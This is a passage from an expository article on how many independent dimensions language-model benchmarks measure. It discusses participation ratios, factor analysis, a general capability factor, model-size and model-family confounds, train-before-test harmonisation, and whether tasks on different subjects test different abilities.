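| MuSR | 3 × 188 | 2.4 | 49.4% | 3.0 |
| AgentBench | 5 × 25 | 2.2 | 60.0% | 4.2 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 301 × 12 | 2.0 | 69.7% | 11.5 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, six scores | 6 × 4,576 | 1.7 | 75.6% | 6.0 |
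| BFCL | 1,000 × 109 | 1.5 | 81.0% | 98.3 |
| GPQA | 3 × 188 | 1.4 | 83.3% | 3.0 |
| MATH | 7 × 188 | 1.3 | 88.5% | 6.7 |
| GAIA | 3 × 3,098 | 1.2 | 91.1% | 3.0 |
| EvalPlus | 4 × 125 | 1.2 | 90.8% | 3.9 |

BigCodeBench has by far the highest counts, although its makers describe all its problems simply as practical coding. BFCL, the function-calling leaderboard with 20 categories, has a count of 1.5, with 81% of the variance in one direction. SWE-bench Verified falls between them at 7.9. The table gives its largest component as 34.4%. Sha and Zhao give 50.5% in one passage, but a component that large would limit the count to less than 4, so the table's figure is probably right for this matrix.

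The six scores of the Open LLM Leaderboard count as 1.7 independent tests. By the formula above, BBH and MMLU-Pro, which correlate at 0.96, count as 1.04 tests between them. Removing MMLU-Pro changes the six-score count by less than 0.02. Removing IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, changes it by 0.30, the most of the six. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, calculated the ratio from correlations, which gives every benchmark equal variance, and got 1.78 for the same 4,576 models, so the low count doesn't result from how the scores are scaled. The count also varies with the choice of benchmarks. Wang found a count of 7.12 for 31 benchmarks that range from coding and mathematics to writing and images.

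The leaderboard's 1.7 and BigCodeBench's 28.9 are not directly comparable. The leaderboard figure comes from six average scores and could never exceed 6, while the BigCodeBench figure comes from 1,140 individual passes and fails. Averaging lowers the count because it cancels much of the luck in individual items. MMLU-Pro counts as 6.8 tests when analyzed by question, but only 1.1 when analyzed by the average scores for its 14 subjects. Converting scores to passes and fails raises the count. When Sha and Zhao recoded the leaderboard's six scores as passes above 40% and fails below, the count rose from 1.66 to 2.96, with no change in the underlying results.

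### What chance alone would give

If every result were an independent coin toss, two tasks tried by *N* models would still have an average squared correlation of about 1/*N* by chance. Putting this into the shortcut formula for *T* tasks gives almost exactly *TN*/(*T* + *N*), the baseline that Sha and Zhao derive from random matrix theory. For the 500 tasks and 134 agents of SWE-bench Verified, this baseline is 67,000/634, or 105.7. The observed value of 7.9 is 7.5% of that.

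Across the 22 benchmarks, the observed count ranges from 1.5% of the baseline for BFCL to 81% for MuSR, a reasoning test, with a median of 21%. A count can easily fall below the baseline, because the baseline treats all results as coin tosses, with no model better than any other. A difference in overall ability between models is enough to lower the count. The percentage also depends on the size of the matrix. MuSR's is high largely because it has only three scores, so its count can't fall far below the baseline.

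The size of the matrix biases the count itself. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, studied this problem for brain recordings, where researchers can observe only some of the neurons and present only some of the possible stimuli. For large matrices they found that, approximately,

1/observed count = 1/rows + 1/columns + 1/true count

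The true count here is the count that unlimited rows and columns would give. If the true count is infinite, the formula reduces to the random baseline. Applying the formula to BenchScope's figures raises the count for SWE-bench Verified from 7.9 to about 8.5 and the count for BigCodeBench from 28.9 to about 37.

The formula fits these benchmarks well, although it assumes more regular data than passes and fails. Sha and Zhao also estimated the same limits by adding models gradually and extending the curve, and got 8.4 and 35.4. To compare several benchmarks at equal size, they cut each to 300 tasks and 50 models. The formula predicts a count of 19.8 for BigCodeBench at that size, and they measured 19.7. SWE-bench Verified fell only to 7.5 and BFCL stayed at 1.5, so BigCodeBench's lead does not come from its larger matrix.

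Sha and Zhao's second MMLU-Pro matrix has 118 models, up from 47 in the first, and its count is 20.8, up from 6.8. By the formula, the extra models should have raised the count only to about 7.4, so most of the increase must come from which models are in the matrix or how their developers and evaluators ran them.

### From 29 dimensions to two or three

BigCodeBench's 29 overstates the number of skills it tests, partly because of pass/fail scoring. Suppose 10% of models pass a hard task, 90% pass an easy one, and every model that passes the hard task also passes the easy one. The tasks never rank two models in opposite orders, yet their Pearson correlation is only 0.11, and they count as 1.98 tests. Equal difficulty reduces the inflation but doesn't eliminate it. If two tasks each have a 50% pass rate and the abilities behind them correlate at 0.8, their pass/fail results correlate at 0.59.

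Tetrachoric correlation is the usual remedy. As *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, it treats a pass or fail as showing whether a score on a hidden continuous scale is above or below a cut-off, which is set by the task's pass rate. The method finds the correlation between two tasks' hidden scales that best accounts for how many models passed both tasks, only one, or neither. Sha and Zhao found that this correction roughly halved their counts, from 28.9 to about 16 for BigCodeBench and from 7.9 to about 4 for SWE-bench Verified.

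The correction is unreliable when there are few models. It estimates the correlation for each pair of tasks separately, so the results may not form a valid correlation matrix, and some eigenvalues can be negative. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters* substitutes the nearest valid matrix. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) also obtained an invalid matrix, using 29 models and 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge. The researchers could not use the matrix for their planned factor analysis. BigCodeBench also has far more tasks than models, so its corrected count of 16 is a rough estimate.

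Sha and Zhao next asked how many of BigCodeBench's components are larger than chance would produce. They shuffled the results 100 times to break the links between tasks and recalculated the eigenvalues each time. A component counted as significant if it was larger than the corresponding one in 95% of the shuffled matrices. Eight components passed. The first was 12 times its threshold, but the eighth exceeded its threshold by only 3%. Parallel analysis, a related test that also compares eigenvalues with those of random data, gave nine.

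A significant component may still depend on the particular models in the sample. Sha and Zhao therefore split the models randomly into two halves 50 times and checked whether the components found in each half matched. The average correlation between halves was 0.86 for the first component, 0.69 for the second, and below 0.5 for the rest. Three components were also enough to reproduce the full ranking of models almost perfectly. Sha and Zhao conclude that BigCodeBench has eight or nine significant dimensions, of which two or three are reliably reproducible.

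The estimate of two or three may be too low. Each half contains only about 76 models, which makes small components harder to find. The components after the first two are also nearly equal in size, with the third holding 2.2% of the variance, the fourth 1.5% and the ninth 1.2%. When components are this similar in size, small changes in the data can rotate their axes, so the two halves may contain the same group of skills but divide it differently. A fairer check would test whether the third to eighth components together span the same space in both halves.

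### Noise that passes for diversity

The participation ratio cannot distinguish a new skill from an unreliable measurement. Suppose two tests measure the same ability, each with a reliability of 0.5, so half of the variance in each is noise. Their correlation is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, by the formula for noisy correlations given earlier. The participation ratio is then 2/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6, even though the two tests measure only one ability. For ten such tests, it would be 3.1.

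An evaluator who chose tests to raise the count of independent tests would favour bad ones. For example, a test scored by coin toss is unrelated to every other test in the suite, so it would look like a perfect addition.

Noise inflates the counts of real benchmarks too. Sha and Zhao simulated 100 models taking 500 pass/fail tasks that depended on 1 to 20 known abilities. The participation ratio put the simulated benchmarks in nearly the right order, with an average rank correlation of 0.98, but it overstated the number of abilities by a factor of 1.5 to 8, with the largest error when there were few abilities. Tetrachoric correlation removes only part of this overstatement, because it corrects for the pass/fail cut-off but not for luck in a single attempt.

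Del Giudice shows how much correcting for reliability can lower the participation ratio. For 30 narrow traits in a personality questionnaire answered by 617,180 people, the ratio was 10.8. Spearman's correction reduced it to 7.5, and a statistical model of the individual answers reduced it to 6.5. With so many people, sampling error could not have caused the drop.

AI evaluators have an advantage over psychologists here because a model can take the same test twice without remembering it. Chun and colleagues measure twice to remove noise. Wherever the formula would multiply a result by itself, they multiply the results of the two runs together instead. Independent errors then cancel on average, while lasting differences remain. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), which studies the internal workings of language models, splits its data into two halves for the same reason. It notes that noise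 raises the ratio, while small samples spread out the eigenvalues and lower it, so an uncorrected figure can be too high or too low.

A dominant ability also lowers the count. Sha and Zhao describe the participation ratio as an upper bound on the number of dimensions, but their own results for BFCL contradict this: the ratio is 1.5, while parallel analysis found three significant components. The ratio uses squared eigenvalues, so a component with 81% of the variance largely determines it, even when the smaller components are real. Del Giudice notes more generally that the effective number can be larger or smaller than the number of underlying factors, because noise raises it and correlation between factors lowers it.

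### Does dividing by the number of tests give a share of independent information?

Sha and Zhao divide the participation ratio by the number of tests and call the result information density. For the Open LLM Leaderboard this is 1.66/6, or 0.28, and they conclude that only 28% of the reported scores carry independent information. The number is easy to understand, but it doesn't measure the share of scores that carry independent information.

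One problem is that the density depends heavily on the number of tests. Suppose again that every pair of tests correlates at 0.8. The density is 0.24 with six tests and 0.12 with 12, so each test seems to have lost half its independent information. Yet the share of a test's variance that can't be predicted from the others only falls from 0.24 to 0.22. It would stay above 0.2 even with hundreds of tests, when the density would be close to zero.

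The two measures also disagree on real data. For the 12 physical-AI benchmarks, the participation ratio is at most 3.1, so the density is at most 0.26. In Navasardyan and Davtyan's regressions, an average of 0.48 of a benchmark's variance could not be predicted from the other 11. Some of that is noise, so the true figure is probably lower. A reader could take either number as the suite's share of independent information, even though the second is nearly twice the first.

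The participation ratio also doesn't behave like a quantity of information. Adding a test can never destroy information, but it can lower the ratio. Two unrelated tests count as 2. Adding an exact copy of one changes the eigenvalues to 2, 1 and 0, so the three tests count as 9/5, or 1.8. Sha and Zhao found this effect on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where adding a part of BBH raised the ratio by 24% but adding a part of MATH lowered it by 28%. The ratio measures how evenly the variance is divided among directions, and another mathematics score can make the division less even.

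The right measure depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) compares ways of choosing a few benchmarks from a large collection. If the goal is to predict all the other scores, a good choice is a benchmark that resembles many others. If the goal is to collect as much information as possible, in the sense of entropy, the best addition is the benchmark that the chosen ones predict worst, even if it is unrelated to all the others and doesn't help predict them. Smola also finds that explaining 90% of the variance takes 2 components for the 57 subjects of MMLU and 8 for a pool of 114 benchmarks. These components can predict most scores approximately, but the remaining 10% could include an important test.

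A safety test can easily be the only one of its kind in a suite. Take a suite with nine capability tests that rank models identically and one unrelated test of refusing harmful requests. The eigenvalues are 9 and 1, so the participation ratio is 100/82, or 1.22. Dividing by the ten tests gives a density of 0.12. Someone who read this as 12% independent information might drop most of the suite at random, and would probably lose the only test of refusal.

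## What do the tests have in common, and does the answer depend on the models?

An effective number of tests doesn't show what the overlapping tests share. Psychologists invented factor analysis to find out what mental tests have in common, and researchers have applied it to language models since 2023. Recent analyses mostly find a general factor, a single statistical dimension on which nearly all benchmark scores load positively. Researchers disagree about whether it comes from one underlying ability, the size of the models, or developers working on every skill at once. The answer also depends on which models are tested, so the same 12 benchmarks can count as two tests or nearly five.

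### Factor analysis and principal components

Principal components capture variance that includes noise and whatever is specific to one test. Factor analysis tries to exclude both and describe only what the tests share. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies factor analysis to language models for this reason, and stresses that the analogy with human testing is mathematical, not cognitive.

With a single factor, the assumption is that

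score on a test = loading × factor + remainder

where the scores and the factor each have a variance of 1, and the remainders of different tests are unrelated. The loading is the correlation between the test and the factor. Its square is the share of the test's variance that the factor explains, and two tests correlate at the product of their loadings. Researchers look for the loadings that come closest to reproducing the observed correlations.

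Suppose four tests all correlate at 0.5. A single common factor with loadings of √0.5, or 0.71, reproduces the correlations exactly, so it explains 50% of the variance. The first principal component has an eigenvalue of 2.5 out of 4, or 62.5%, because it also includes some of the variance specific to each test. If the four tests were uncorrelated, the first component would still hold 25% of the variance, while a factor would explain none. The difference shrinks as tests are added, and with 40 tests correlated at 0.5 the first component holds 51%.

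Principal axis factoring is one way to find the loadings. It replaces each 1 on the diagonal of the correlation matrix with an estimate of the variance that the test shares with the others. It then calculates the eigenvalues and loadings, uses the loadings to improve the estimates, and repeats until the estimates converge. In the example they converge to 0.5, and a single eigenvalue of 2 accounts for all the shared variance.

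Percentages from principal component analysis and factor analysis are easy to confuse. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (Holm, Hansen and Nielsen, 2024) reports that one principal component explains 75% of the variance in a suite of eight Danish-language tests, and that one factor explains 95%. A factor that fits well can't explain more of the total variance than the first principal component, so the 95% is probably a share of the variance that the tests have in common.

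With two or more factors, the loadings are not unique, because rotating the factors produces different loadings that fit the correlations equally well. Researchers usually pick a rotation in which each test loads mainly on one factor, and they may also let the factors correlate. Several correlated factors can then describe much the same data as one general factor, so finding three factors does not rule out a general one.

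### Deciding how many factors to keep

Random data contain no factors, but some eigenvalues of their correlation matrix exceed 1 by chance. The Kaiser criterion, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, will therefore keep some noise. Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, is stricter. The researcher generates many random matrices with the same number of models and tests as the real one and calculates their eigenvalues. As in the shuffling test that Sha and Zhao applied to BigCodeBench, each real eigenvalue must exceed the corresponding random one in, say, 95% of the matrices. The researcher checks the real eigenvalues from largest to smallest and keeps factors until one fails this test.

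*AGC-Bench* (2026), a suite of creativity tests, reports a strong common factor across 83 models and six domains. The largest eigenvalue was 4.89, or 81.5% of the total of 6, compared with a threshold of 1.53 from 1,000 random matrices. The factor remained after the researchers removed the influence of fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, so it reflects more than that ability.

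A very strong first factor makes parallel analysis insensitive to later ones. If the first eigenvalue for ten tests and 156 models is 7.75, the other nine sum to 2.25. The second eigenvalue in random data of this size is about 1.3, so a second factor would have to account for more than half of that 2.25 to be retained, and parallel analysis would miss a real but modest second ability.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos instead chose the number of factors that best predicted hidden scores. Two factors gave the smallest error, and adding more made the predictions worse. This rule is practical for filling in missing scores, but it can miss real abilities. Less than a quarter of their matrix was filled, which may be too little data to estimate a third factor well enough for it to improve the predictions.

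### From three factors to one

An early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found three factors. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a single general factor in a much larger sample. One component also dominated the data collected for *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reached similar results with newer models.

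| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis | Three factors, together 82% of variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | General factor, about 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Principal components | First component nearly 80%, first three about 97% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | First component 90% |
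| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | One factor, 75% |

Some later papers credit Ilić and Gignac with a figure of 85%, but Ruan and colleagues attribute it to an earlier paper by Ilić alone.

The three factors that Burnell and colleagues found in 2023 were comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension covered tasks such as answering questions about a passage, and language modelling meant predicting the next word in ordinary text. BBQ, the bias test whose accuracy scores later turned out to track reasoning benchmarks, already loaded on the reasoning factor. Burnell and colleagues chose the number of factors with the Hull method, which balances goodness of fit against simplicity. With almost as many tasks as models, the fit was poor. The comparative fit index was 0.70, below the minimum of 0.90 that researchers usually want. A Bayesian analysis, which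 copes better with small samples, grouped the tasks similarly.

The three factors are compatible with a general factor. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling. Reasoning and language modelling correlated at 0.22, as expected if they were related only through comprehension, since 0.51 × 0.43 is about 0.22. A general factor almost identical to comprehension could therefore explain all three correlations, although each is very uncertain with only 29 models.

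The separate language-modelling factor may be due largely to the mix of models. Developers had tuned eight of the 29 to follow instructions, and this tuning correlated positively with the reasoning factor (0.44) and negatively with the language-modelling factor (−0.50). Developers now tune nearly every model they offer to the public, and most current suites don't score next-word prediction. A factor analysis of today's scores is therefore unlikely to find the same contrast between tuned and untuned models.

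Haznitrama and colleagues took their scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. They used principal axis factoring, and parallel analysis indicated one factor. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76, so the factor explains at least 58% of the variance in each. If every pair of the ten benchmarks correlated at 0.75, they would count as about 1.7 independent tests. The results are strong evidence of a dominant dimension but weak evidence that there is no second one, because the first factor leaves little variance in which parallel analysis could detect another.

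Krakauer argues that the general factor has begun to weaken. On four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among the four models released since September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Even if the four tests were unrelated, the first component would explain about 60% of the variance among four models by chance, so the later figure is little evidence that a general factor exists, let alone that it has weakened. Krakauer calls the small sample the main problem with the data and treats the conclusion as provisional.

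### Is the general factor just model size?

Ruan and colleagues studied 77 models from 21 families, each a series of similar models in different sizes. Within a family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute, the amount of calculation used in training. Some families got more capability than others from the same compute.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) concludes that the dominant factor in such data is largely a proxy for model size. Psychologists can use ordinary factor models because human abilities have no known equivalent of the scaling laws that link a language model's size to its performance. Researchers who apply these models to language models without accounting for size will tend to find a factor that reflects size and interpret it as general ability. Principal component analysis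 has the same weakness and also counts measurement error as capability.

Kearns proposes a statistical model in which an AI model's size helps predict a set of capabilities, and those capabilities predict its scores, with some measurement error. When fitted to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the statistical model no longer had a dominant factor. Its capability estimates also predicted scores on held-out tasks better than the principal-component method.

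Whether to remove the effect of model size depends on the purpose of the analysis. A developer choosing among models of one size learns nothing from a factor that mostly separates small models from large ones. But for someone deciding whether a larger model is worth its price, that factor is the main result. Size would also dominate the scores whether training improved one ability or a thousand separate ones, so finding a size factor doesn't explain why the scores rise together.

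### One ability, or many that improve together?

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to benchmarks created since 2023, including agent tasks, computer-aided design and video. The first component explains only about half of the variance. Its largest weights are all positive and similar in size, from 0.19 to 0.30, so it still looks like general capability. In parallel analysis, the second component was of borderline significance and the rest were consistent with noise.

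Models score high on the second component if they are good at tasks such as operating a computer but weaker at understanding video and at the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a similar second factor in different data, with versions of Claude taking four of the top five places. Their factor also separates coding from competition mathematics, but it groups web search by agents with mathematics, so the second dimension is only partly the same in the two analyses.

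Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers improve them all because customers want them all. AlphaGo is an example of a separate ability, since it was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models fit the "deep" explanation better. They learned to predict text from the web and overtook specialised systems on many language tasks.

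Psychologists have argued over the same two possibilities for more than a century. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, a pattern in the correlations, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that would cause the pattern. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the pattern can arise without such a capacity. Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated skills, and each test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests share about 250 of their 500 skills, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. Factor analysis then finds a single factor that fits almost perfectly, even though no single ability underlies the scores. Correlations alone therefore can't distinguish a deep world from a contingent one.

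Epoch AI sees the second component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data, which would be wasteful if one ability determined performance on every task. But that spending is ambiguous evidence, because training on specialised data could still improve unrelated skills.

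A better test would be a benchmark that measures something unusual that developers have not trained for. If its scores still followed the general component, a deep ability would be a more likely explanation. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more attention, which would make the known exceptions unrepresentative.

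Haznitrama and colleagues came close to running such a test. They adapted three psychological tests for language models: completing a pattern of shapes, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and working out a card-sorting rule that changes without notice. Across ten models, the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, as we would expect if a deep ability affected both. But accuracy on the picture version of the pattern test barely correlated with that average (0.09). With about ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this result is too imprecise to settle the question.

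A more direct test would be to train copies of one model on a single skill and then measure unrelated skills. Broad gains would favour one deep ability, while gains confined to the trained skill would favour separate ones. Comparing finished models can't replace this experiment, because their developers chose what to train them on.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Some of the variety in benchmark scores comes from differences in how models were prepared for the tests. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) describes how developers increasingly use knowledge of evaluation tasks when they train models. This differs from training on the test's own questions, and the paper doesn't treat it as misconduct. Still, a model that has practised many multiple-choice questions can outscore an equally capable one that hasn't.

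To remove this advantage, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, 2026) gave every model the same training for a benchmark before testing it. They used 61 models from six families, with up to 14 billion parameters each, and 24 benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples each. They trained each model separately for each benchmark, producing 1,464 versions. For every version, they tried three learning rates and kept the one that did best on separate validation questions.

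The table compares the models as released and after this training. The participation ratios are approximations calculated from the published shares of the largest components.

| | As released | After equal training |
|---|---|---|
| Average Kendall's tau between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Average tau between NQ-Open and the other benchmarks | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Tau between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
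| First component, all 61 models | 70% | 86% |
| First component, 26 Qwen models | 74% | 93% |
| Participation ratio, all 61 models | 2.0 | 1.3 |

Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, a set of factual questions that models answer in their own words, went from an outlier to a typical benchmark. Most of its apparent independence had come from differences in how the models were prepared, so an evaluator who looked only at the released models might have kept it by mistake.

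The extra training could have created the agreement by making the models more alike. Zhang and colleagues checked this with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, using documents from 2025 that none of the models could have seen. They ranked the models by perplexity before the extra training and compared this ranking with the benchmark rankings after it. For base models, which have had no instruction tuning, the rankings agreed well, with an average tau of 0.78, so the common order existed before the extra training. For instruction-tuned models the agreement was only 0.51, which the researchers expected, since instruction tuning tends to improve benchmark scores but make a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

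The result does not settle the dispute in favour of a deep ability. Each model was trained separately for each benchmark, so the scores measure how well it learns a task from examples. A model may learn all 24 tasks well even if training for one doesn't help with any other. That would fit a contingent world in which larger models learn everything faster. The first component did correlate with pre-training compute, and the models ranged widely in size, from 70 million to 14 billion parameters.

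The choice of benchmarks may also have raised the agreement. Most of the 24 are multiple-choice, and none tests agents. The researchers left out six others because of anomalies during training, such as more than 20% of the models failing to improve. Outsiders also cannot apply the method to many commercial models, because the owners restrict further training.

Zhang and colleagues present the method as a complement to ordinary testing, suited to choosing a model that a company will adapt for its own use. Someone assessing a chatbot as released should leave differences in the models' preparation in the data. If a developer neglected one kind of safety training, users will face the resulting problems, even if equal training would have removed them.

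### The same tests with different models

MATH and MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, are both on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Across all 4,576 models, Sha and Zhao found a Spearman correlation of about 0.5 between them, which suggests partial overlap. Among 188 models with public scores on every subtask, the correlation was −0.64, which suggests that models that do better on one test tend to do worse on the other.

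Sha and Zhao mainly attribute the reversal to model size, but their figures don't support this. Controlling for size left the correlation among the 188 models almost unchanged, at −0.63, and lowered it only to 0.32 in the full population. Something else about the smaller sample must matter more. It contains a disproportionate number of well-known models, which can create a negative correlation. If models become well known by being good at either mathematics or reading long stories, those that are bad at both will be missing, so models within the sample that are good at one will tend to be worse at the other.

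Restricting a sample to strong models has a similar effect on whole suites. Wang calculated the participation ratio for 12 benchmarks from the two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard. It was 2.11 for all 295 models, but 4.80 for the half with the highest average scores. The root-mean-square correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.65 to 0.37.

Most of the drop follows from selecting the stronger models, so it is weak evidence that those models are more specialised. If scores follow a normal distribution, keeping the top half removes 64% of the variance in average ability, which is the main thing the benchmarks share, and leaves the variance specific to each benchmark unchanged. Starting from 12 tests that all correlate at 0.65, this selection alone would lower the correlations to 0.38 and raise the count to about 4.6, only slightly below the observed 4.80.

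Two other suites in Wang's study also had higher counts among the stronger half of their models. The count rose from 1.88 to 2.86 for the six benchmarks of the newer leaderboard, and from 2.63 to 4.74 for LiveBench. It fell from 7.12 to 5.71 for a collection of 31 more varied benchmarks, but that collection had only 49 models to begin with, and halving the number of models lowers the count by itself. A rough correction for sample size changes the figures to 8.3 and 7.5, which removes about half of the fall.

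A high count among leading models is still useful to a buyer who will only consider those models. Tests that rank the whole market similarly may rank these few candidates differently. The difference in rankings may also be noise, which makes up a larger share of the variance when the models are close in ability.

To see how the count changes with ability, Sha and Zhao sorted the 4,576 models by average score and moved a window of 500 models along the list. The participation ratio of the six benchmarks was 2.65 among the weakest models, fell to 1.40 in the upper middle, and recovered to 2.52 among the strongest. The fall became steeper when they gave every benchmark equal variance within each window, so bunching near the top of the scale doesn't explain it. They suggest that the count recovers because leading developers train in more varied ways, some concentrating on reasoning and others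 on knowledge or instructions. The high count among the weakest models could be partly noise, since many of them probably answer hard questions at close to chance.

The sample of models also changes over time. On SWE-bench Verified, the average share of tasks that agents solved rose from 25% to 66%, while the participation ratio fell by 28% (17% in another passage of the same paper). Part of this fall is a ceiling effect, since tasks that almost every agent solves hardly contribute to the ratio. Sha and Zhao therefore looked at the 70 of the 500 tasks whose variance changed by less than 20% between early and late agents. On these tasks, the ratio moved between 13.6 and 18.2 with no trend.

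That check doesn't rule out a real loss of variety, because the 70 tasks may not be typical. Later agents did become more alike, with the average correlation between two agents' results rising from 0.43 to 0.55. Putting one randomly chosen early agent into the late group raised the count in 86% of trials.

This benchmark's second-largest component separates agents from before and after 2025 almost perfectly. Sha and Zhao attribute this split to a change in how agents navigate a code repository. A sample of only recent agents would probably lack that component, even with the same 500 tasks.

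### Models with common ancestors

Factor analysis treats each model as a separate observation, so related models weaken its evidence just as they weaken a correlation. Sha and Zhao's data on 22 benchmarks include more than 8,400 model evaluations but only about 700 model families. In the 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, 17 of the 29 models came from OpenAI or Cohere. Even models from different companies are loosely related. Krakauer points out that they learn from overlapping web text, that developers try to improve on earlier models with each release, and that developers aim for high scores on the same known benchmarks.

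Related models make chance patterns look significant. Suppose 50 unrelated models take ten unrelated tests. The largest eigenvalue is typically about 1.8 by chance. If each model appears in the score matrix three times, the correlations and eigenvalues stay the same, but parallel analysis now compares them with random data for 150 models. The threshold for that many models is below 1.6, so the chance pattern passes. Real relatives are not exact copies, so the effect is usually smaller.

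They can also change what the factors mean. A family of 20 variants has 20 times the influence of a single model, and a quirk that all 20 inherited from one base model may appear as a dimension of ability. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept one version of each model for a related reason. If the same model appeared under several settings, their matrix could look simple because of repeated measurement instead of shared capability.

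Resampling individual models is a weak test of whether a result depends on one model family. *AGC-Bench* repeated its analysis on 500 random subsets of 60 of its 83 models, and the general factor was stable. But each subset usually keeps most of any large family, so a pattern that comes from one such family would usually remain. Resampling whole families, as Desai and colleagues did, is a stricter test.

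Claudiness would be a good candidate for it. The ten models at its two ends come from two companies, but parallel analysis counted them as ten observations. A borderline component with so few independent sources is weak evidence about abilities in general. It may still help predict the scores of the next model from either company, if that company's training priorities stay the same.

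## Do tasks on different subjects test different things?

Tasks on different subjects often test the same things, at least for current language models. A test's subject is a poor guide to how models will rank on it, and two questions on one subject can demand different reasoning. Researchers have therefore looked for better ways to compare tasks, such as by how similar their wording is or which internal features of a model they activate. These measures need few or no scores, so they can find duplicates before anyone runs an evaluation, but they can miss what makes a task hard.

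### Categories and subjects

The 20 categories of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) form the seven groups mentioned earlier. Besides the group of three simple-call categories, Sha and Zhao found a group of six categories that require several function calls, one of five categories of extended dialogue, and one of two web-search categories, which correlate at 0.91. Three categories stand alone. (The published list accounts for only 19 of the 20.)

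One of the three categories tests whether a model recognises that none of the available functions fits a live request. It correlates negatively with most of the other categories, perhaps because models that call functions readily also call them when they shouldn't. BFCL's effective dimensionality of 1.5 does not show this exception.

MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects range from physics to economics, but their scores have an average correlation of 0.95, and mathematics and physics scores correlate at 0.99. The 14 scores therefore count as only 1.1 tests under the formula for equally correlated tests, 14/(1 + 13 × 0.95²).

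The questions may still test different abilities. In *Position*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied factor analysis to 1,000 individual MMLU-Pro questions answered by 72 models. The four main factors seemed to reflect kinds of reasoning: multi-step calculation, recall of specific facts, explanation of concepts, and application of knowledge to cases. Within psychology and within physics, questions varied widely in which factors they loaded on. If every subject mixes several kinds of reasoning, averaging scores by subject will hide differences between those kinds.

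The factor names are tentative because GPT-5 proposed them after reading the 100 questions most strongly linked to each factor, and the researchers then revised them. The names have some outside support, since the factual and conceptual questions correlated only weakly with two difficult science and mathematics benchmarks, as we would expect if those questions test something other than formal reasoning.

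Averaging has a similar effect on agent tests. In the Harbor study, Shi and colleagues found that the largest component explained 67.1% of the variance in benchmark averages but only 32.0% of the variance in individual tasks. Luck in single attempts accounts for some of this gap.

### One software library or seven

BigCodeBench asks models to write practical programs using libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. Sha and Zhao tested whether covering more libraries makes a set of tasks more diverse. They chose three sets of 100 tasks, each in a different way, and calculated the effective dimensionality of each set from the results of 153 models.

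| How they chose the 100 tasks | Effective dimensionality |
|---|---|
| From seven libraries | About 19 |
| From one library, pandas | About 18 |
| With the most similar pass/fail patterns | About 10 |

Adding six libraries made almost no difference. The count can fall well below 18 for 100 tasks, as it did in the set the researchers chose for similar pass/fail patterns. Because they chose the tasks that way, the result can't show what made the tasks alike.

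Sha and Zhao also tried to predict how strongly two tasks correlate from the libraries they share, the difference in their difficulty, and the length of their solutions. Together, these features explained 10.6% of the variance. An evaluator who had not yet run any models would do even worse, because difficulty is measured from models' scores.

Sha and Zhao attribute the other 89% to the logical structure of the tasks, such as the algorithms they require, but they did not measure this structure. Much of the 89% could instead be noise, which no description of the tasks could predict. With 153 models, each estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.08, which is large compared with the average correlation strength of 0.13.

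### Comparing the wording

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

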